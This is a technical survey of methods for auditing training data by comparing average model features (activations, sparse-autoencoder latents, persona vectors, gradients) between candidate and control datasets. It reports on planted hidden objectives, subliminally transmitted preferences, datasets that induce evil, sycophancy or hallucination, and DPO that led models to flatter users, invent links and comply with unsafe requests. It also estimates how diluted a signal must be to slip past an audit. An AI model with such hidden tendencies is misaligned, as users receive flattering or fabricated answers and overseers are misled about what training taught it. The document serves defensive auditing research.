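$$T^2=\frac{n_1n_0}{n_1+n_0}\,\mathbf d^{\top}S^{-1}\mathbf d$$

The vector $\mathbf d$ contains the differences in averages, and $S$ is the pooled covariance matrix of the features. As *Two-Sample Tests for High Dimensional Means with Thresholding and Data Transformation* (2014) notes, the test works only if the number of features is at most $n_1+n_0-2$. This is easy to satisfy for the 4,096 activations of one layer, but 65,536 latents require at least 65,538 examples across the two datasets. Simpler joint tests that add up squared differences avoid this limit.

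Joint tests of this kind are weak when only a few features shift. If one latent out of 65,536 has a $z$ of 6, it adds 36 to the sum of squares, but chance alone gives that sum a standard deviation of about 360, even if the latents are independent. The Welch test on that latent alone would easily detect the shift. An auditor who doesn't know whether a hidden tendency will affect many features or few should run both kinds of test.

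Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks for any difference between two distributions, including differences that leave the averages unchanged. It starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two examples are, and compares similarity within the datasets to similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(X,X')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)]+\mathbb E[k(Y,Y')]$$

$X$ and $X'$ are random examples from the candidate, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random examples from the control. If the kernel is the inner product, MMD² is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors, so an audit of averages is the simplest case of MMD. The more common Gaussian kernel decreases smoothly as the distance between two examples grows. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) explains that, with this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions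 are identical.

In practice MMD is less powerful than this sounds. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the chance of detecting a difference of comparable size falls as the number of dimensions grows, and language models have thousands. The test also gives one number for the whole dataset, so it doesn't identify which features differ. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared MMD with many single-feature tests on altered image datasets and were surprised that the simple tests did about as well. An audit can reasonably begin with single-feature tests and use MMD as a supplement. If the log-linear view is right, differences that leave the average $\psi$ unchanged also matter less for training.

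### Keeping false alarms down

A single test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm when $|z|$ exceeds 1.96. Applied to 65,536 latents with no real differences, this rule would produce about 3,300 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.95 and keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The threshold rises slowly as the number of latents grows, and would be about 5.6 for the 2.1 million latents that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o.

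Controlling the false discovery rate is a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged latents. If the auditor accepts a share of 10% and the procedure flags 100 of the 65,536 latents, the effective threshold is about 3.8. This method suits an auditor who will examine the flagged latents anyway and can tolerate some wasted effort, while Bonferroni suits an automatic alarm.

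Neither correction helps with differences that are real but trivial. With a million examples in each dataset, a shift of 0.007 standard deviations gives a $z$ of 5, and almost any harmless difference in style is larger than that. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rank their findings by the size of the difference and use the significance test only as supporting evidence.

They also recompute each difference on the odd-numbered and even-numbered rows of the dataset, keep those that have the same sign in both halves, and rank them by the smaller of the two values. The ranking matters more than the sign test, because a feature with no real difference passes the sign test half the time. It is stricter to pick candidates on one half and test them on the other. With 50 candidates, the threshold in the second half is only about 3.3. No split protects against a badly matched control, since a difference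 in style appears in both halves. Chance patterns can also appear in both halves if each contains near-copies of the same example, so it is safer to keep all examples from one source or template in the same half.

Shared templates also make the $z$-values unreliable, because the formula assumes that examples are independent. Suppose the examples come in groups of 20, and those within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The true variance of the average is then 2.9 times what the formula gives, and the $z$-values spread 1.7 times as widely as they should. Geneticists face the same problem when they test thousands of genes at once. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) gives an example from gene-expression data in which the $z$-values fit a curve with a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1. With that spread, an audit of 65,536 latents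 with a threshold of 4.95 would produce about 13 false alarms instead of almost none.

The auditor can instead measure the spread directly by running the whole audit on pairs of datasets that he or she believes to be clean. The auditor records the largest $|z|$ for each pair and sets the threshold so that few clean pairs exceed it. Random halves of one clean dataset are not suitable pairs because they differ only by chance, while a candidate also differs from its control in style and source. Medical researchers calibrate their studies similarly with negative controls, which are outcomes that a treatment should not affect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2021) stresses that negative controls should be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. So if the candidate and control come from different suppliers, the two datasets in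 each clean pair should too.

Estimating the audit's false-alarm rate takes many clean datasets. If none of 20 independent clean pairs produces a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 pairs without a false alarm. Few developers have that many clean datasets, so most can estimate the rate only roughly.

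### When only part of the data carries the signal

The calculations so far assume that every example carries the tendency. If only a share $\varepsilon$ does, the difference in averages shrinks by a factor of $\varepsilon$ while the noise stays about the same. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of examples, the number needed to detect the difference grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

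In the earlier example of even and odd endings, the average score shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, and 10,000 responses from each source gave a $z$ of about 7. If only 10% of the candidate's responses come from the prompted model, $z$ falls to 0.7, and it takes a million responses from each source to restore it. At 1%, it takes 100 million. For a shift of $d$ standard deviations in the affected examples, the number needed in each dataset for an 80% chance of detection is approximately

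$$n\approx\frac{2\,(z_{\text{threshold}}+0.84)^2}{(\varepsilon d)^2}$$

With $d=0.1$, this gives:

| Share of examples with the signal | Needed per dataset, one score chosen in advance | Needed per dataset, search over 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,600 | 6,700 |
| 10% | 160,000 | 670,000 |
| 1% | 16 million | 67 million |

Searching all the latents instead of testing one score takes about four times as much data, provided one of the latents responds to the signal as strongly as the score does. If only a tenth of the examples carry the signal, detecting it takes a hundred times as much data as it would if they all did. Even with the 2.15 million Olmo 3 demonstrations and a control of the same size, a search over 65,536 latents would probably miss this signal if fewer than about 6% of the examples carried it. Small experiments are even less sensitive. Hadley and Gultepe compared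 the average activations of 512 examples with those of 512 controls, and at that size a shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives an expected $z$ of only 1.6.

In the log-linear view, dilution also weakens what the model learns, so some signals an audit misses would have had little effect. But a strong signal can matter even in a small share of the data. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to about 5% of prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence, and the model trained on the data acquired it. An audit should find such a trait more easily than a weak one that is equally diluted, because the affected examples differ more from the rest. If they differ from ordinary answers by two standard deviations on some feature, a 5% share shifts the average by 0.1 standard deviations, as much as the weak tendency did when every example carried it.

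The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a random sample is enough when the tendency is widespread. A sample of 6,700 examples is as informative about a corpus of a billion examples as about one of a million. Sampling fails for rare subsets. If a million examples include 100 bad ones, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Averaging over every example still dilutes the signal, so it helps to test subsets also. Suppose the 1% of examples with the weak signal all come from one of 100 sources. Testing each source separately requires 100 times as many tests, which raises the threshold to about 5.8. But the auditor needs only about 8,800 examples per source, or 880,000 in total, instead of 67 million. Bhalla and colleagues similarly group examples by the concepts in their responses and compare each group with the rest.

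If the affected examples are rare but individually unusual, the auditor can count extreme values. Suppose 1% of examples score four standard deviations above the rest on some feature, and the scores otherwise follow a bell curve. With 10,000 examples in each dataset, the difference in averages has a $z$ of only 2.8. But about 98 candidate examples score more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 14 in the control, a difference of about eight standard errors. Donoho and Jin developed this idea in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* into a general test that compares the number of extreme values at many thresholds with the number expected by chance. Counting extreme values can't help with the even and odd endings, where every response has one of the same two scores and none is extreme.

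*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding rare differences between image collections. Its own method computes features for every image and compares the distribution of each latent, while an older method, VisDiff, has models describe random samples. The tests used pairs of photo collections where the distinguishing object appeared in 5% to 50% of the images. As the object became rarer, VisDiff's results tended to get worse, but those of the full comparison did not. Flora and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate how typical each image is of one collection rather than the other. It found useful examples in some cases where no latent matched the object.

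### Computing time

Running a text through a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, compared with about six for training, which also requires computing gradients. Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $1.6\times10^{10}$ operations per token. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, can perform nearly $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the auditor's software achieves 40% of that, one H100 processes 10 million tokens in about 7 minutes and a billion tokens in about 11 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, processing a billion tokens costs about $33. Running a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents adds about 3% to the computation.

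A control as large as the candidate dataset doubles the computation unless the auditor can reuse earlier results. The two forward passes take four operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so a full audit takes two thirds as much computation as training a model of the same size once on the candidate. That is a small saving over training the model and testing it. The audit takes much less computation if the auditor uses a random sample or a reference model smaller than the one the developer will train. If the features come from a middle layer, the auditor can also stop the forward pass there, which saves about half the computation.

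Having the reference model write its own answers takes longer than processing existing text, because the model must produce tokens one at a time and uses the hardware less efficiently. Logit-linear scores need an extra pass for each suspected behaviour, so checking 50 behaviours takes 51 passes. Computing gradients takes about as much compute as training.

Once the features have been computed, reusing them for further comparisons takes little compute. Flora and colleagues spent about 10 hours on one H100 computing features for more than a million images, after which each comparison took a few minutes. Jiang and colleagues reuse their latents in the same way, and found that having a language model read the texts and propose differences cost two to eight times as much. People also need time to review the flagged latents. At five minutes each, 200 latents would take an auditor about 17 hours,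 longer than the H100 takes to process a billion tokens.

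## Which features should be averaged?

The tests work the same way for any feature, so the auditor must choose which one to average. Researchers have used raw activations, trait directions, SAE latents, logit-linear scores and gradients. The features easiest to describe in words are often not the ones most closely tied to what training does.

### Activations and trait directions

Raw activations need the least preparation. Let $h(p,r)$ be the activations at one layer of the reference model, averaged over the tokens of a response. The auditor computes

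$$\mathbf d=\bar h(\text{candidate})-\bar h(\text{control})$$

and doesn't need to suspect any particular behaviour. This difference can be clear even when individual examples are hard to tell apart. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the researchers plotted the activations of chosen and rejected responses. The two clouds of points mostly overlapped, but their centres were clearly apart, and shuffling the labels made the centres coincide. A joint test found a significant difference in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

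The drawback is that $\mathbf d$ is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. One way to interpret such a vector is to add it to the model's activations and see how the answers change. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, did this with the average last-token activations of datasets that carried hidden preferences. For Qwen3-14B, the method correctly predicted that training would make the model name pandas, Ronald Reagan and the UK more often. It also predicted more mentions of New York City, but training made these much rarer. They added the dataset's average without subtracting a control, so their vector also contained whatever the data shared with ordinary text. They reported the best result over a range of strengths, but an auditor may not know which strength to trust.

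An auditor who suspects a trait can instead build a trait direction $v_t$. This is the average activation of responses that show the trait minus that of responses that don't. The feature is a response's position along that direction:

$$a_t(p,r)=\frac{\langle v_t,h(p,r)\rangle}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

If the control is the reference model's own responses to the same prompts, the difference in averages is called the projection difference. It equals the position of $\mathbf d$ along $v_t$, so it adds no information to the raw activations. Its advantages are that the result has a name and that the auditor runs one test instead of 4,096, which lowers the alarm threshold from about 4.4 standard errors to 1.96.

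A trait direction can't detect a shift perpendicular to it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 20 directions unrelated to a shift together capture, on average, only about 0.5% of its squared length. A direction can also respond to something other than the trait it is named after. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured post-training datasets along a sycophancy direction and found the highest averages in maths word problems and Python exercises. These datasets may teach a model to please its users, or the direction may respond to some harmless property of their style.

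### Latents

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector $h$ into latents $z$ and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. The auditor needs an SAE trained on the reference model but doesn't need a list of suspected traits. Most latents have labels, so a difference in averages usually comes with a description.

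The latents miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Call this error $e=h-\hat h$. If the auditor averages everything over tokens in the same way, then

$$\mathbf d=W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta\bar z+\Delta\bar e$$

where $\Delta$ means candidate minus control. The auditor can therefore calculate how much of the raw difference the latents explain and test the remainder separately.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can be important. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary on four models at once, which left 31% to 53% of the variance in those models' activations unexplained. They then planted three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two further models, and trained a second dictionary on what the first had missed. In all six cases, the top-ranked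 latent of the second dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. Wu and Che were auditing models, and a shared dictionary probably reconstructs each model less well than a dedicated one would, but a data audit also misses whatever its dictionary fails to reconstruct.

### Scores and gradients

Logit-linear scores require a list of candidate system prompts $s_1,\dots,s_K$. Each response has $K$ features, $\Delta_{s_1}(p,r),\dots,\Delta_{s_K}(p,r)$, and the text of each prompt serves as its feature's name. However, a system prompt changes more than the trait it describes. A prompt that asks for sycophancy may also make the model warmer, so a dataset that is friendly but not sycophantic could score highly on the sycophancy feature.

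The length adjustment mentioned earlier also has a side effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides each preference pair's score by the combined length of the two responses:

$$w=\frac{\Delta_s(p,r^+)-\Delta_s(p,r^-)}{\ell^++\ell^-}$$

This gives short pairs more weight than the calculation based on the log-linear view does.

A fixed list can't reveal a behaviour that nobody put on it. Hu and colleagues avoid the list with SALVE. When they applied it to their preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment, it also recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait.

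Gradients need no list either. For one example, the gradient of the training loss is

$$g(p,r)=-\nabla_\theta\log\Pr\nolimits_\theta[\,r\mid p\,]$$

with one entry for every weight in $\theta$. If the reference model is the model that the developer will train, the average $\bar g$ over the dataset gives the first step of gradient descent exactly. The model's own responses have an expected gradient of zero, as the earlier identity implies, so the natural baseline is already known.

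Unfortunately, nobody can read a list of 8 billion numbers. The auditor can ask how training would affect a specific behaviour, such as answering "owl". If $B$ is the log-probability of that answer, a first step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta B\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta B,\bar g\rangle$$

This again requires a suspect. It covers only a small first step, whereas real training takes many steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Taking the gradient with respect to one layer's activations needs less compute and gives a result short enough to compare with a trait direction, as Hadley and Gultepe did.

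Another option is to find influential examples with gradients and describe them with a different feature. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) splits a model's responses during reinforcement learning by whether their estimated influence on training is positive or negative, then uses a sparse autoencoder to find what characterises each group.

### Names and causes

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, but the effect of training on a dataset depends on how making its texts more probable changes the model's other answers. Number lists from an owl-loving teacher need not activate a latent labelled "owls", yet training on them can make a model prefer owls. A dataset about owl conservation would activate the latent strongly but might not change the model's preferences. This kind of mismatch occurred in Vetter and colleagues' experiment, where the web documents strongly activated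 latents linked to misalignment but did not reliably cause it.

Bhalla and colleagues offer a reason to expect names and causes to coincide more often in preference data. They treat a latent's activation, a position along a direction and a logit-linear score as different estimates of one quantity, $\log c_i(p,r)$, which measures how strongly a response expresses concept $i$. If the reward that training maximises is a sum of such terms, the ideal trained model $M'$ satisfies

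$$\log\Pr\nolimits_{M'}[\,r\mid p\,]=\log\Pr\nolimits_M[\,r\mid p\,]+\frac1\beta\sum_i\log c_i(p,r)+K(p)$$

where $K(p)$ depends only on the prompt. Training then amplifies every concept that contributes to the reward, including ones the developer never intended. But the derivation assumes that the concepts are statistically independent and that training reaches its optimum. An auditor must also have a feature that measures the right concept, and for subliminal data no latent may do so.

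Logit-linear scores are a compromise: they have readable names, and in the log-linear view their averages depend directly on the average $\psi$ that drives training. Gradients are even closer to training but harder to name. It therefore makes sense to use latents to generate hypotheses, and gradients or raw activations to check whether those hypotheses leave much of the difference unexplained.

### Pooling and grouping

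The best pooling rule depends partly on where in a text the signal appears. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly activations at different token positions pointed to New York City's name, both in ordinary data and in data with a hidden preference for the city. The two datasets hardly differed at early positions, but the gap grew later in the text. This favours using the last token for this kind of signal. In chat data, however, the last token is often punctuation or an end marker, so the auditor should check what it represents.

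A latent's firing frequency can mean the share of tokens on which it is active or the share of responses in which it is active at least once. Suppose 10% of responses in both datasets contain an apology, but those in the candidate contain five apologies each instead of one. A latent for apologies would be active in the same share of responses in both datasets, but on about five times the share of tokens in the candidate. Counting responses works better for a stock phrase that appears once per response.

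An average can hide how a feature varies between examples, even when the pooling rule is fixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, samples from FLAN, a collection of many different tasks, had a lower average along the sycophancy direction than the maths word problems (0.122 compared with 0.168). But 24% of the FLAN samples lay in the extreme upper tail, compared with 15% of the word problems. Reporting the tail alongside the average takes almost no extra work.

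Grouping latents can also help, because an SAE often spreads one concept over several of them. Suppose ten latents each shift by 0.02 standard deviations and vary independently. With 10,000 examples in each dataset, each latent has an expected $z$ of 1.4, but their standardised sum has an expected $z$ of 4.5. Grouping 65,536 latents into 5,000 clusters would also lower the Bonferroni threshold from 4.95 to about 4.4, so the cluster would have a reasonable chance of triggering an alarm. The gain is smaller if the latents tend to activate together, and shifts in opposite directions within a cluster cancel.

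There is no single correct way to form the clusters. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have the same direction in activation space but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. Clusters based on direction may therefore differ from clusters based on activity.

### Comparing datasets with a sparse autoencoder

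Jiang and colleagues published a complete procedure for comparing datasets with latents in December 2025. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record which of an SAE's 65,536 latents are active anywhere in it. For each latent, they subtract the share of texts that activate it in one dataset from the share in the other. They keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences, all above three percentage points. A language model rewrites each latent's label after seeing ten texts that activate the latent and ten that don't, then condenses the results into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, a language-model judge checks every response for each hypothesised property.

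The researchers tested the latent comparison on datasets with known differences. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones. The other used film descriptions from different genres. GPT-5 compared the five top latents with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 for an unrelated one. The latents averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for films. As a baseline, GPT-5 read the two datasets and described the main difference itself. Its descriptions scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for films. The SAE had no clear advantage for differences this obvious.

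The SAE method did better on the responses of different AI models, where nobody knew the answer in advance. The baselines asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe differences between individual responses, then summarised or clustered its descriptions. The SAE's hypotheses corresponded to larger differences on average. The method saved the most tokens when comparing one model's responses with those of many others, using 3.5 million while the baselines used 25 to 28 million. With only two models, it used 0.7 million, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 million for the baselines. In comparisons of two sets of responses, its hypotheses described the distinctive responses about as completely as the baselines' did, or slightly less so. An audit usually compares two datasets, so the smaller advantage probably applies.

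The procedure would need changes to detect a coordinated shift. The three-point cutoff excludes a latent that is active in 10% of control responses and 12% of candidate responses. With 10,000 responses in each dataset, that difference has a $z$ of 4.5, so an auditor should replace the cutoff with a statistical threshold. Another concern is that about 4,000 of the latents had no labels, possibly because Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, had removed many harmful features. An auditor looking for harmful behaviour would particularly want those features.

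Comparing latents one at a time can also miss a behaviour that depends on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore look for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occur together unusually often. In 10,000 demonstrations used to train Tülu 3, they found that prompts with maths, lists and mathematical formatting went with responses about hope, because many maths answers included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3 had learned to say this, even in response to some programming questions that had several parts and featured a character. A language model searching the same data for correlations did not find this one. Testing pairs requires stronger evidence for each one, because 65,536 latents form 4.3 billion such pairs, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 6.8.

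### Would another autoencoder find the same latents?

Repeating an audit with the same reference model and SAE gives the same latents, but an auditor who trains a new SAE may get different ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random initial weights. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, a fairly generous standard that allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Of the latents, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

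The unstable latents were active less often, and their labels more often referred to fragments of words. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. However, a weak hidden tendency might involve these latents, so an audit that ignores them could miss it. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the total activation energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between SAEs with different seeds.

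The amount of training data makes a larger difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For an older design, the figures were 28% and 47%. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that an audit's latents are reproducible.

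Plausible labels aren't evidence either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred between seeds, but a language model could still write labels that predicted when the latents would activate.

Two audits can still agree when their latents differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lay in much the same subspace. Auditors should therefore compare the vectors $W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta\bar z$ from the two audits as well as the lists of flagged latents. If the vectors agree, the difference is probably real even if the labels are unreliable. A developer who audits data regularly could use the same published SAE each time so that results remain comparable, and repeat important audits with a few others. These studies compared SAEs rather than whole audits, so they don't establish how often a flagged difference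 would recur with a different SAE.

### Matching features to goals

| Feature | Detecting a difference | Naming the behaviour | Finding the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Broad, with no suspicion needed | Poor, though adding the difference to a model gives clues | Ranks examples by how unlike the control they are |
| Trait directions | Sensitive to listed traits and nearly blind to others | Easy if the trait is on the list | Ranks examples by a named trait |
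| SAE latents | Good for concepts in the dictionary | The best starting point without a suspicion, but labels need checking | Good if a few examples activate a latent strongly |
| Logit-linear scores | Sensitive to listed system prompts | Easy if the behaviour is on the list; SALVE can search for others | Ranks examples by agreement with a system prompt |
| Gradients | Closest to the first step of training, but expensive | Poor without a behaviour to test | Ranks examples by their estimated effect on a chosen behaviour |

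## Does the comparison predict what ordinary training data will teach?

A difference between averages is useful to a developer only if it predicts how training will change the model. Two projects have tested this by measuring the data first and training afterwards. One used trait directions on datasets designed to change a model's character and on real conversations. The other used sparse-autoencoder latents on an unaltered public preference dataset. Both had some success with traits that are visible in the data, but the strongest results came from the easiest tests.

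### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic way to build trait directions. Given a trait's name and a short description, a program writes prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite, and the reference model answers them. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of answers. To check the vector, the researchers add it to the model's activations while it writes. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model flatter the user, and adding the evil vector makes it talk about unethical acts.

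The recipe needs little data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to models without post-training and uses 100 responses per trait, from 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction. But the reference model must be able to display the trait. At some checkpoints the researchers could not build a vector, because the model's answers were incoherent or did not express the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a similar failure for some traits in finished open models, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could replace the missing one. An auditor may therefore lack a vector for the harmful traits that a well-behaved reference model refuses to display.

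A vector can also represent more than the trait it is named for. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) concludes that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so a dataset's position along such a vector could partly reflect how often its responses refuse requests.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues generated datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) in a model trained on them. Some effects were unexpected. For example, models trained on wrong answers to school maths problems displayed all three traits. The researchers computed each dataset's projection difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This measures how much further the dataset's responses lie along a trait's persona vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on the data and scored how strongly they displayed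 each trait. Datasets with a larger projection difference generally produced more of the trait, and Anthropic says the measure did "a good job" of predicting which datasets would induce which traits. The shift in a model's activations along the vector also correlated strongly with its change in behaviour, but an auditor can measure that shift only after training.

A correlation across such datasets probably overstates how well the method would work on ordinary ones. Many of the datasets display the trait openly and have large effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuning on trait data raised the trait's expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. When datasets range from harmless to extreme, even a crude measure will put them in roughly the right order. Suppose a measure explains 90% of the variance in outcomes across such a collection. If its standard deviation across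 ordinary datasets is a fifth as large, and everything else that affects the outcome stays the same, it will explain about 26%.

The test on real conversations is therefore more informative. The researchers ranked examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and language models, by projection difference. They then fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked examples, the lowest-ranked examples and a random sample. Models trained on the highest-ranked examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random sample, and models trained on the lowest-ranked typically showed less. This held even after a language model was used to filter out responses that openly displayed the trait, so the ranking evidently reflected something that the filter did not remove. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay projected strongly onto the sycophancy vector,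 and responses to vague questions promoted hallucination. But the experiment compares the two ends of a ranking, as logit-linear selection does, and does not show that a slight shift in a whole dataset's average would be a reliable warning.

### A separate test by retraining

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested the projection difference on the same two models. They used four datasets, each half benign and half made up of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistaken maths. They scored every example, trained either without the highest-scoring examples or on those alone, and measured how evil or sycophantic the resulting model was.

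They compared the projection difference with influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For a trait direction $v$, the influence of an example is, up to sign,

$$\mathcal I_v = v^{\top}J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1}J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ describe how the activations on the training text and on a test text respond to changes in the weights, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss. Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference from this formula by making three simplifications. They drop $H$, replace the product $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$ with the identity matrix, and replace $g$ with the difference between the activations of the training response and those of the model's own response.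 The second simplification assumes that training changes the activations identically on every text.

That assumption should be most accurate when the training examples resemble the test questions, and the results fit this. The projection-based scores beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions. On the maths mistakes, where the examples look nothing like the questions used to test for evil, the projection difference became less reliable than the influence-based methods. A simpler score that leaves out the model's own responses sometimes failed there, so including those responses as a control helped most in this harder case. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the control, 57 seconds without it, and more than 1,100 seconds with influence functions.

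Kowal and colleagues also tried the scores on OASST1, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on all the English examples raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The simpler score did best on this dataset. A model trained on only the 5% of examples ranked safest by that score also reached 67 on instruction-following, and scored 0.8 for evil. This result is useful for filtering, but the full dataset did so little harm that there was not much to predict.

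### The Dolci preference data

Bhalla and colleagues audited Dolci, the post-training data of Olmo 3. Their reference model was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Dolci's demonstrations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on this model's activations, then ran Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs through the model and the autoencoder to forecast what the pairs would teach. Afterward, they trained the model on the pairs with DPO so they could compare the forecast with the outcome.

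The researchers grouped latents that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters. For each preference pair, a latent counts as $+1$ if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens of the chosen response but not of the rejected one, $-1$ in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The average over a cluster $R_m$ is

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf 1[r_{i,g}>0.01]\Big)$$

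where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens on which latent $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected responses. A positive value means that pair $i$ rewards the concept.

They next sorted the preference pairs by content into 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs each. They grouped the pairs by which clusters were active in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. Two pairs about violent fiction therefore land in the same group even if the chosen response is a refusal in one and a story in the other. If the researchers had instead grouped the pairs by what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, any later test for such a distinction would only have reflected how they formed the groups.

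For every group and cluster, the researchers subtracted the average $u$ outside the group from the average inside it. Subtracting the average of the other pairs removes tendencies of the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. The 512 groups and 814 clusters give about 417,000 differences, which the researchers narrowed down with minimum sizes and the split-half check described earlier.

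While this view starts from concepts in the responses, a second starts from the prompts. It clusters latents by the prompts on which they are active, selects the pairs whose prompts express a cluster most strongly, and tests whether their chosen and rejected responses differ in an unusual way. This is useful for a behaviour such as refusal, which can be a safeguard or a fault depending on the context. A dataset that rewards refusing to help with a poison could have the same overall average as one that rewards refusing to help with a recipe.

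The researchers had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured the same latents in both sets of answers. Across clusters, the predicted and observed changes agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95) for the view that starts from responses, and 0.58 (about 0.76) for the view that starts from prompts. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the small size of many prompt clusters, which cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, too few to change the model noticeably.

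The researchers also used the audit to predict that DPO would weaken the model's refusals, because in some groups of pairs the chosen responses complied with unsafe requests that the rejected responses refused. On public benchmarks of harmful requests, the model complied with more of them after DPO. In one example, the earlier checkpoint refused an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the DPO model largely complied and added disclaimers. The researchers found the same pattern in other models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The DPO models also refused fewer harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous. Preference training had made the models more compliant in general, which is welcome when the requests are harmless.

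The prompt view led to more specific forecasts that the model would flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links to answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after DPO, and nearly all the links were invented.

The fan fiction shows how hard it is to trace such a behaviour to particular examples. The researchers removed the matching pairs from the preference data, but DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the demonstrations the model had trained on earlier. They suspect that other preference pairs had amplified what the model had already learned. An audit of the preference data alone would not have found those examples.

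### What the agreement shows

DPO trains the model to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones, so if it works at all, the model's answers to the same prompts should come to resemble the chosen responses. The $R^2$ of 0.9 confirms that they do so roughly in proportion to the differences in the data, as the log-linear view would lead one to expect. It is little evidence that the audit could foresee how training changes answers to prompts unlike those in Dolci, where unpleasant surprises are more likely.

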